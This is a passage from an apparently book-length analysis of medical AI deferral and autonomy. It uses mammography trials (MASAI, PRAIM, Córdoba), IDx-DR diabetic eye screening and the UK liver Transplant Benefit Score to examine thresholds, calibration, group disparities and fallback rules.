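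Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases that the program passes to a human at each threshold. A hospital could use this to estimate its errors without waiting to learn who was ill, but only if the program's probabilities are right.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on deferral comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of scans scored 10. Another 0.7%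 got no score from the software and had standard double reading instead.

The rule therefore determined which scans got a second reader, and every scan got at least one. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the scan themselves.

The results below come from Hernström and colleagues; Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*; and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancers* are cancers found after a normal scan, before the next screening round or within two years.

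| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

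The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these include the ones that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI arm would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. Hall (2026) quotes them in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* as saying that the trial was not large enough to show superiority. The trial is good evidence that most scans don't need a second reader under this arrangement, but only weak evidence that screening misses fewer cancers with AI.

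The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening round would have found in time. Others may be *overdiagnosis* (cancers that would never have harmed the woman), and chance may explain part of the gap. The sensitivity figure counts all of them as successes. Overdiagnosis probably doesn't account for most of them, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and the AI arm found no more of the lowest-grade, non-invasive ductal cancers than the control arm. Results from the next round would help to show how much each explanation contributes.

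The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the deferral rule, because the AI arm also showed radiologists a score and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues displayed the scores on purpose, hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-score scans and miss fewer cancers on high-score ones. This relies on radiologists' tendency to be influenced by AI, the same tendency that misled them in the experiments with wrong advice. In this trial, the gains evidently outweighed any losses.

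The rule saved work on low-scoring scans, but radiologists' judgement kept false alarms down among the high-scoring ones. The software rated 655 scans extra-high, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 made.

This balance could change as radiologists get used to the software. The interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the advantage was larger in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. That trust may have helped here, but it could do harm if the software became less reliable.

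Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

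### Software that checks the radiologist

In PRAIM, a German study, two readers still examined every scan, and software checked their decisions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that supplied the software. The software tagged more than half of the scans as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist cleared one of these scans, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

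The safety net avoids a weakness of the sepsis alarm, which gave staff no prompt to look at the patients it missed. In PRAIM the radiologists read every scan, so they could find cancers that the software had tagged as normal, and the software could flag cancers that they had cleared. The alert also appears only after the radiologist has made a first judgement, which reduces the risk of automation bias.

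Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of these cases, the programme recalled 541 of the women, and 204 had breast cancer, which was 12% of all the cancers in the group. About 38% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group, so the alerts were a good use of the radiologists' time. Radiologists rejected the alert in the other 1,156 cases, and the study did not follow those women for long enough to show how many had cancer.

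After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls did not increase. The safety net's 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000, so it could account for most of the gain. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI, where most of the extra cancers were invasive.

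PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists' choice of viewer distorted the comparison. They could open each scan in Vara's viewer or their usual one. Some used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual one for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported difference depends on how well the researchers corrected for this. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, they found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but MASAI remains the stronger evidence.

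### Scans that no radiologist reads

A more ambitious rule would let the software clear some scans by itself. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish study from 2020 in which Dembrower and colleagues proposed a "no radiologist" stream for scans with low scores. They also proposed further tests, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for women with high scores whom two radiologists had cleared. These tests could find cancers that do not show on a mammogram because they would add new information.

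Google researchers then tried to learn from past cases which scans to defer (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). Their system, CoDoC, needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It uses these to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, and defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. Unlike the simple form of Chow's rule, which sets one fixed penalty for deferring a case, CoDoC allows for the possibility that clinicians also struggle with the cases that are hard for the AI.

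On old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers, and it would have cut the radiologists' workload by two thirds. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It improved three, and the paper showed that no deferral rule based on the systems' scores could have significantly improved the other two. A hospital should therefore check that its clinicians do better than the AI on the deferred cases before it adopts a deferral rule. All of CoDoC's results come from historical records, so they do not show how radiologists would behave if given only the difficult scans.

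The PRAIM records give some idea of what human readers add on scans that the software tags as normal. There were 154,891 such scans in the AI group. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them for discussion, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. If two radiologists each spent the measured average of 39 seconds on every scan, finding each cancer took roughly 170 hours of reading.

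By Chow's rule, radiologists should do those readings only if finding one such cancer is worth more than whatever else they could do with 170 hours, such as examining women with symptoms. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

This calculation may make human reading look less useful than it is. In the control group, the software tagged 107,164 scans as normal but didn't show radiologists the tag, and they found 25 cancers among those scans. That is about one in 4,300, compared with about one in 7,700 when at least one radiologist used the viewer that displayed the tag. The numbers of cancers are small and the difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that radiologists looked less carefully at scans tagged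 as normal. If so, hiding the tag would make them more likely to catch cancers the software missed.

A Spanish trial has since tested this kind of rule prospectively. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues in Córdoba enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and reported the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). They applied both ordinary double reading and a second strategy to every woman's scans. In the second strategy, the software alone cleared the scans it classed as low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

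The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, so on recalls it failed the trial's test for being no worse than double reading. The increase occurred with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image, detection and recalls stayed about the same and the workload fell by 65.5%.

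ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The detection rates imply a difference of about 30 cancers, not 43, so the two counts may not be directly comparable. Most of the 11 were probably hard to see, because only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer in 91% of those cases.

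Because every scan also had a standard double reading, no woman in Córdoba depended on the software alone. This protected the participants, but the trial therefore did not test how a programme performs once radiologists stop reading two thirds of its scans. The results also exclude cancers that both strategies missed, which only a count of interval cancers would reveal. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot's team also called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

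### Cancers with low scores

A deferral rule uses only the software's score, so it can't help a patient who is ill but has a low score. Such cases are common among interval cancers. In the Norwegian screening data analysed in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, only about 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 on the earlier scan. Under the MASAI rule, a single reader would have read the earlier scans for the other 55%.

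A second reader would not have found most of them, though. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, radiologists saw no sign of cancer on the scans of 82 women (69%). Some of these tumours may have grown after the scan, and others may have been present but not visible on the X-ray.

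The Norwegian results may also reflect a limit in the images themselves. Four AI systems tested on data from that programme had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928, and the Norwegian researchers suggest that AI may have reached a plateau on this task. As with the sleep recordings described earlier, similar scores suggest a limit but don't prove one. If the plateau is real, finding more of these cancers will take other tests, such as MRI, or more frequent screening.

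### Scores that no longer fit the rule

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best possible when the program's estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. On remote-sensing images, separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between errors and deferrals than Chow's rule.

Overconfident software can do a lot of damage without any visible sign. Suppose the blood-test software reports probabilities twice as far from 50% as they should be, up to the limits of 0% and 100%. A patient with a true risk of 35% gets a reported risk of 20%. A rule that passes to a human any patient with a reported risk between 25% and 75% now catches only those whose true risk is between 37.5% and 62.5%, which is a quarter of all patients instead of half. The software is wrong on 19% of the cases it keeps, while its reported risks imply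 an error rate of about 4%.

Exaggeration of this kind hardly changes how the software ranks patients, so the AUC can be good despite it. To detect the problem, the hospital has to compare the reported risks with patients' outcomes, including those of patients whose scans the software did not pass on to a human. The hospital could also have a human read a random sample of the cases in which the software is confident. This would take some time but would show how often the software is wrong in such cases.

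Scores can also shift when the software moves to a new population or scanner. The manufacturer had set Transpara to put about a tenth of scans in each score group, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10. Radiologists therefore did over a quarter fewer second readings than they would have if a tenth had scored 10, though the trial's results were still good. The developers of the PRAIM software set its thresholds using German scans and aimed to tag 60% as normal. It tagged 56.7%, across machines from five manufacturers.

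Software updates have similar effects. In the Norwegian data, Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the update would have cut the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from 12.9% to 6.5%. A different update could raise that share without any change to the hospital's written rule. Hospitals therefore need to recheck their thresholds after each update, and the evidence from MASAI strictly applies only to the version it tested.

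### Patients for whom abstaining works less well

A rule that improves average accuracy can still widen the gap between groups of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five data sets of images and text and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five, but on one set of photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

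In one data set, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid and then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. These patients most need the software to work, but abstaining did not reliably improve its accuracy for them.

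Having a model abstain when it is unsure can raise its accuracy for one group of patients and lower it for another, because it can be confidently wrong about some groups more often than others. Suppose that among 100 patients in a badly served group, the model is confidently right about 20, confidently wrong about 40, and unsure about 40, of whom it gets half right. Its accuracy is 40%. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it is right about 20 of the remaining 60, and its accuracy falls to 33%. In a better-served group, with 60 confident right answers, 10 confident wrong ones and 30 unsure cases, of which it also gets half right, the same rule raises accuracy from 75% to 86%.

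Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. They score each prediction by the model's confidence, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If a group's scores form a bell curve or one of several similar symmetrical shapes, abstaining raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

Deferral can reduce harm even when the model is less accurate on the cases it still decides. If a doctor decides the unsure cases and gets 90% of them right, errors fall from 60 to 44 in the badly served group and from 25 to 13 in the other. Both groups are better off, although the first now has more than three times as many errors as the second, up from 2.4 times. Jones and colleagues did not measure what happens to the deferred cases, so their results are a reason to check each group separately rather than to avoid deferral.

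They also tested a remedy, training the model to reduce its error in whichever group its error was highest. The models then had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining improved accuracy in every group. This training requires records of each patient's group, which are often missing. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the population it drew on has an immigrant background.

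A group can also consist of patients with a particular form of the disease. MASAI found more cancers of most types with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, against 40 with double reading), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Chance could explain the difference. A smaller Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, even though two radiologists still read every scan. Another study found no sign that the software gives lobular cancers lower scores. A programme that adopts the MASAI rule should count its interval cancers by type, because a rise in missed lobular cancers would hardly show in the total.

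## Diabetic eye screening: an AI that works alone within narrow limits

In April 2018, the US FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic eye disease. In a press release, the FDA (2018) called it the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. In the Córdoba breast-screening trial, by contrast, radiologists read every scan that the software cleared.

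In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease often causes no symptoms until late, and treatment works best early, so US guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination. Many patients do not go, so their usual care is no examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, a 2024 study, cites attendance of 50% to 60% among Medicare patients with diabetes, and 30% to 40% in smaller health systems and low-income city populations.

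A staff member in a primary care office takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough to analyze. A second looks for signs of damage, such as bleeding, and combines its findings into a single answer on whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend that a specialist consider treatment.

### What each restriction prevents

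The limits below come from the press release and from the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reprints.

| Restriction | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Only adults of 22 or over with diabetes, no diagnosed retinopathy and no visual symptoms | Telling someone who already needs an eye doctor to come back in a year |
| Not in pregnancy | Waiting a year while the disease progresses quickly |
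| Only the Topcon NW400 camera | Misreading images unlike those in the trial |
| Only diabetic retinopathy, including swelling of the central retina (macular oedema) | Taking a negative result as proof that the eyes are healthy |
| Only two answers, "refer to an eye care professional" or "rescreen in 12 months" | Relying on a finer grading than the software can give |
| No answer if the photographs are too poor | Guessing from an image that hides the disease |

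If the images are too poor for the software to give a result, the patient must be retested or see an eye specialist. Breast screening has similar fallback rules, but they depend on a risk score instead of image quality. Under ISO 14971, the image check is a protective measure, while most of the restrictions on which patients can be tested are only information for users. For example, the software cannot tell from a photograph that a woman is pregnant, so staff have to ask.

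Results from a German diabetes hospital support two of the limits. The hospital used a European version that grades the disease on a four-level scale. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grade matched the ophthalmologist's in only 54% of patients with readable images and was too high in 41%. It did much better on the simpler question of whether the disease was more than mild. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 83% for that question in an overlapping group of patients. The hospital also used a second make of camera for 47 patients, and staff failed to get a full set of images from 40% of them, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The gap is large, though the cameras may have served different kinds of patients.

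### The trial behind the authorisation

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, along with cross-sectional scans, and expert readers graded these without seeing the software's result. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of diabetic eye disease.

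Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The trial's statistical model estimated sensitivity at 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity, corrected for the selective recruitment, at 90.7%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of patients, though about a quarter needed eye drops to widen their pupils first. IDx, the company that made the software, paid for the trial, and an outside contractor blocked its access to the software and results until the trial ended.

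An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test, where experts set the right answers from the same photographs the software analyzed. In the trial, the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina, and saw it in three dimensions. Some of the ten-point drop in sensitivity is probably due to poorer photographs taken by beginners, but some is due to disease that four flat photographs do not show. Missing that disease is an intrinsic error that the laboratory test could not have revealed.

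The German results support the same conclusion. In 26 patients, IDx-DR gave a milder grade than the ophthalmologist who examined the eye directly. Ophthalmologists who graded the photographs of these patients also gave a milder grade in 88.5% of cases. Poschkamp and colleagues found that an ophthalmologist working from the photographs had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 90% and 83% for the software. Having a doctor read every photograph would therefore have prevented many needless referrals, but probably not much missed disease.

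Direct examination by an ophthalmologist is an imperfect alternative. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which it detected 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease, measured against the same grading scale.

### When a third of patients get no answer

The German hospital did not widen patients' pupils, and Hunfeld and colleagues' protocol did not let staff retake photographs the software rejected. Of Poschkamp's 1,716 patients, 571 (33%) got no result, either because staff could not take the photographs or because the software could not read them. These were hospital inpatients, and many fell outside the US limits, so a US primary care office should get results for a larger share of its patients.

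Poschkamp and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 52.7% across all patients, which counts ill patients as undetected if the software gave no answer for them. If the hospital referred everyone without an answer to an ophthalmologist, however, it would miss only 18 of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, and two of those 18 had severe disease. Screening with the same software would therefore detect either 53% or 94% of these patients, depending on how the hospital handles missing answers. Referring everyone without an answer would add 571 referrals, bringing the total to 900.

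From the paper's counts, 23% of the patients who got no answer had more than mild disease, compared with 16% of those who got one. Those without an answer were also older on average and more likely to have cataracts or small pupils.

Many unreadable images can be avoided with practice. When a medical student began taking the photographs, the software rejected the images of 47% of patients on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, the share rose to 19%. Staff at a clinic that screens only a few patients a month may not be able to maintain the skill.

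### The outcome for 1,000 patients

The table applies each study's accuracy and share of missing answers to a hypothetical screening population in which 20% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, assuming the disease is equally common among patients with and without an answer. The 20% is close to the 19% in the US trial, excluding selectively recruited patients.

| Patients out of 1,000 | US trial | German hospital |
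|---|---|---|
| No answer | 40 | 333 |
| Ill and correctly referred | 167 | 120 |
| Ill and missed | 25 | 13 |
| Referred without needing it | 71 | 91 |
| Correctly told to rescreen in a year | 697 | 443 |
| Total sent to a specialist | 278 | 544 |

The German column has fewer missed cases mainly because the software decided fewer cases. This also led to nearly twice as many visits to a specialist.

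In the US column, 175 ill patients need to see a specialist: the 167 whom the software flags and about eight of the 40 who get no answer. If only half of them go, about 87 remain untreated, more than three times as many as the software misses. Improving attendance could therefore prevent more harm than improving the model.

Several studies have found that patients are more likely to attend follow-up when they get their screening result immediately. In a trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients attended after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade the images (*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 2025 review). In a US programme that used IDx-DR to assist human graders, 35.5% of patients attended within three months, compared with 12% in the comparison group (*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake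 for diabetic retinal assessment*, 2025 review). LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that patients who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend. Even with AI, about half of the patients in Rwanda and two thirds of those in the US programme did not attend.

Whether AI screening is better than usual care depends on how many patients already see a specialist. If half of the 1,000 would have gone for their yearly examination anyway, 100 ill patients would have seen a specialist. To match that, 57% of the 175 ill patients the software detects would have to follow up. In a US trial among young people, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), 22% of the control group went for an examination, while 64% of those with a positive AI result did.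 At those rates, 112 ill patients would see a specialist with AI screening and 44 without it. The 64% is uncertain because only 25 participants had a positive result, but the software helps most where few people go for examinations.

### A fallback when the specialist is far away

A different system, made by Google, shows what happens when a clinic has many rejected images and no specialist nearby. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics in Thailand over eight months and observed nurses using the system. Under usual care, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a distant specialist, who typically replied within one or two weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that a reply could take ten weeks. The software could in principle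 produce a result in ten minutes.

The software rejected more than a fifth of the images because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses thought many of these trips were unnecessary. For these patients, the software was in one way worse than usual care, where a specialist would have looked at the photograph before asking them to travel.

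Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes, 200 retinal specialists, and a target of screening 60% of patients, or 2.7 million, each year. If the software rejected a fifth of those screened, that would create 540,000 extra visits a year, or 2,700 for each specialist. A fallback rule that is safe in theory would then delay treatment for patients with known disease.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers changed the rule during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This helps only if specialists can read images that the software cannot. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, a 2025 study of Google's system at 45 sites, the software found 20.9% of images unreadable for retinopathy,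 while human graders found 13.1% unreadable. Humans could therefore read at least 37% of the images that the software rejected. Patients whose images humans cannot read either still need a new photograph or a visit.

In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork in Thailand, specialists also read every image that Google's software graded, as a safety measure. This protects patients during a trial, but Thailand's 200 specialists could hardly do this for millions of people.

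### Why a miss does less harm here than in an emergency

The FDA argues in its decision summary that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings give further chances to find a missed case. A check next year would not help a patient missed by a sepsis alarm, who may need antibiotics within hours.

However, repeating the test the same afternoon would probably repeat the mistake. In a separate test, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software gave 23 of them the same answer every time. A screening a year later helps because the disease has had time to become more visible. The trial supports this, since the software flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

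If all 25 missed patients were screened again a year later and the software found 87% of them, about three would still be undiagnosed. If only half came back, about 14 would be. The decision summary also relies on some missed patients having their usual yearly eye examination, which is a weak safeguard because the product is mainly meant to reach people who skip that examination.

Macular oedema is the most worrying case because it can already threaten sight. The cross-sectional scans found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants. Experts could see it in the photographs of only six. The software flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps because of other damage in the same eyes. The other three would have been told to come back in a year.

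### The maker's liability

The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review that calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The arrangement suits this product because a family doctor who cannot grade a retina cannot check the AI's answer. The American Medical Association also asks developers of autonomous systems to accept liability.

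Accepting liability gives the company a financial reason to keep the software within its limits and to withhold doubtful answers, although it does not help find the 25 patients the software missed. But a company that pays for missed disease and not for needless journeys gains by rejecting more images, and patients like those in Thailand then have to make more of those journeys. The company's promise also may not help a patient who gets the right answer but never reaches a specialist.

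### Patients outside the limits

The restrictions exclude many people at high risk, including those with symptoms or known retinopathy. This is reasonable where eye doctors are available, because these patients need to see one regardless of the software's result. If there are no eye doctors, excluding these patients keeps the software's error rate down but leaves them without an examination.

Other patients meet every condition but still get no answer from the software. In the US trial, 73 participants lacked a complete result. Of these, 48% had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of the other participants, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. The paper reports only the lens difference as significant. These figures are indirect evidence of who gets no answer, because 40 of the 73 were missing the experts' grading, not the software's answer.

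The camera is another barrier, and a 2021 version of the software still worked only with the Topcon NW400. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the manufacturer's later test of a version for a cheaper handheld camera. This camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. More clinics could use it, but it gives the software less information, which may raise the software's intrinsic error. A higher error could still be worth accepting for a patient who would otherwise have no examination.

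Other companies report better results with handheld cameras. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, a 2026 review, gives a sensitivity of 92% to 93% for a rival system called AEYE-DS and reports that it gave a result for more than 99% of patients. The company's staff wrote much of the main report on its trials, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) found a sensitivity of 90.9% in Liberia for a camera that works without the internet or eye drops. That figure excludes patients with no readable eye, whom the software could not assess.

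## The UK liver-offering score: patients a model serves badly

People who fall outside the limits of eye-screening software can still see an eye doctor if there is one nearby, but adults in the UK who need a new liver have no such alternative, because they all compete for the same scarce donated livers. About 700 people were on the waiting list in 2023, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, and 69 had died the year before without getting a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation, uses a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who gets the first offer of many of these livers.

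### How the score ranks patients

Until March 2018, the transplant centre responsible for the donor's hospital usually got the first offer and chose the patient. NHSBT then introduced a national ranking for livers from brain-dead donors. When such a liver becomes available, a computer predicts how long each suitable patient would live with it and how long they would live without a transplant. The score is the first figure minus the second. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the highest score and, if that patient's doctors decline it, to the patient with the next highest.

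NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states two aims: more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These can conflict, since the patient who would die soonest without a liver isn't always the one who would gain the most years from one.

### What a five-year limit hides

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the disadvantage of younger patients to the period that the score covers. Both predictions stop at five years, because the developers had data readily available for that period but not for longer. Living another 35 years therefore counts the same as living another five. Two invented patients illustrate the effect:

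| | Man aged 30 | Woman aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Real gain | 32 years | 11 years |
| Gain within the five-year limit | 2 years | 4 years |

The woman gets the liver, although the man would gain nearly three times as many years. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order, because he would score seven and she would score nine. He would come first only if the limit were above 14 years.

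Putting her first could still be the right decision. She has one year to live and he has three, so both survive if he gets another liver within those three years. The limit does most harm if younger patients' scores stay too low even when they become very ill.

Modelling of patients assessed at the transplant unit in Edinburgh suggests that this happens. Liver disease was equally severe, on average, in patients aged 25 to 49 and in those aged 60 or over. The formula predicted a median survival after a transplant of 1,573 days for the younger patients and 1,599 for the older. Without a transplant, it predicted 861 days for the younger patients and 263 for the older, so the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could expect an offer before their disease reached the usual minimum severity for joining the list, while many younger patients had to wait until theirs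 reached the most urgent level. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes this finding and asks NHSBT to give more weight to years of life beyond the limit.

Predicted survival after a transplant varies so little because about 85% of recipients live at least five years, so most groups average about 4.5 years within the five-year limit. The score is therefore roughly a constant minus the time a patient would survive without a transplant. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, it mostly measures need, although its supporters preferred it to the old system mainly because it would also account for survival after a transplant.

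The target was wrongly chosen, which is one of the four sources of lasting error. More records of the same kind would still leave the 30-year-old in second place. A patient group warned about this problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients has widened, as the group feared. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. By 2023, they waited 156 days longer. The switch from regional to national offering happened at the same time, so the score may not account for the whole increase.

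Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove Trivedi's claim as he put it, but they don't show how many young patients were waiting or how ill they became before an offer came, so the disadvantage could still be large.

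### Cancer that appeared to lengthen life

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added liver cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the formula predicted that having cancer would make them live longer without a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were also 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

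The formula used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and the developers had fitted them to different data. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the fault became obvious only when somebody ran the same patient through both.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, defended the score by pointing out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify giving some of them lower priority, but it does not explain why the score should predict a longer life for a patient with a tumour than for an otherwise identical patient without one.

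NHSBT re-estimated the formula in October 2022 to correct the bias. The patient organisations were still asking in April 2025 whether the correction had worked. Re-estimating the same models could correct the cancer fault but not the five-year limit, which remained after the revision.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The scheme may have saved lives overall despite these faults. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse.

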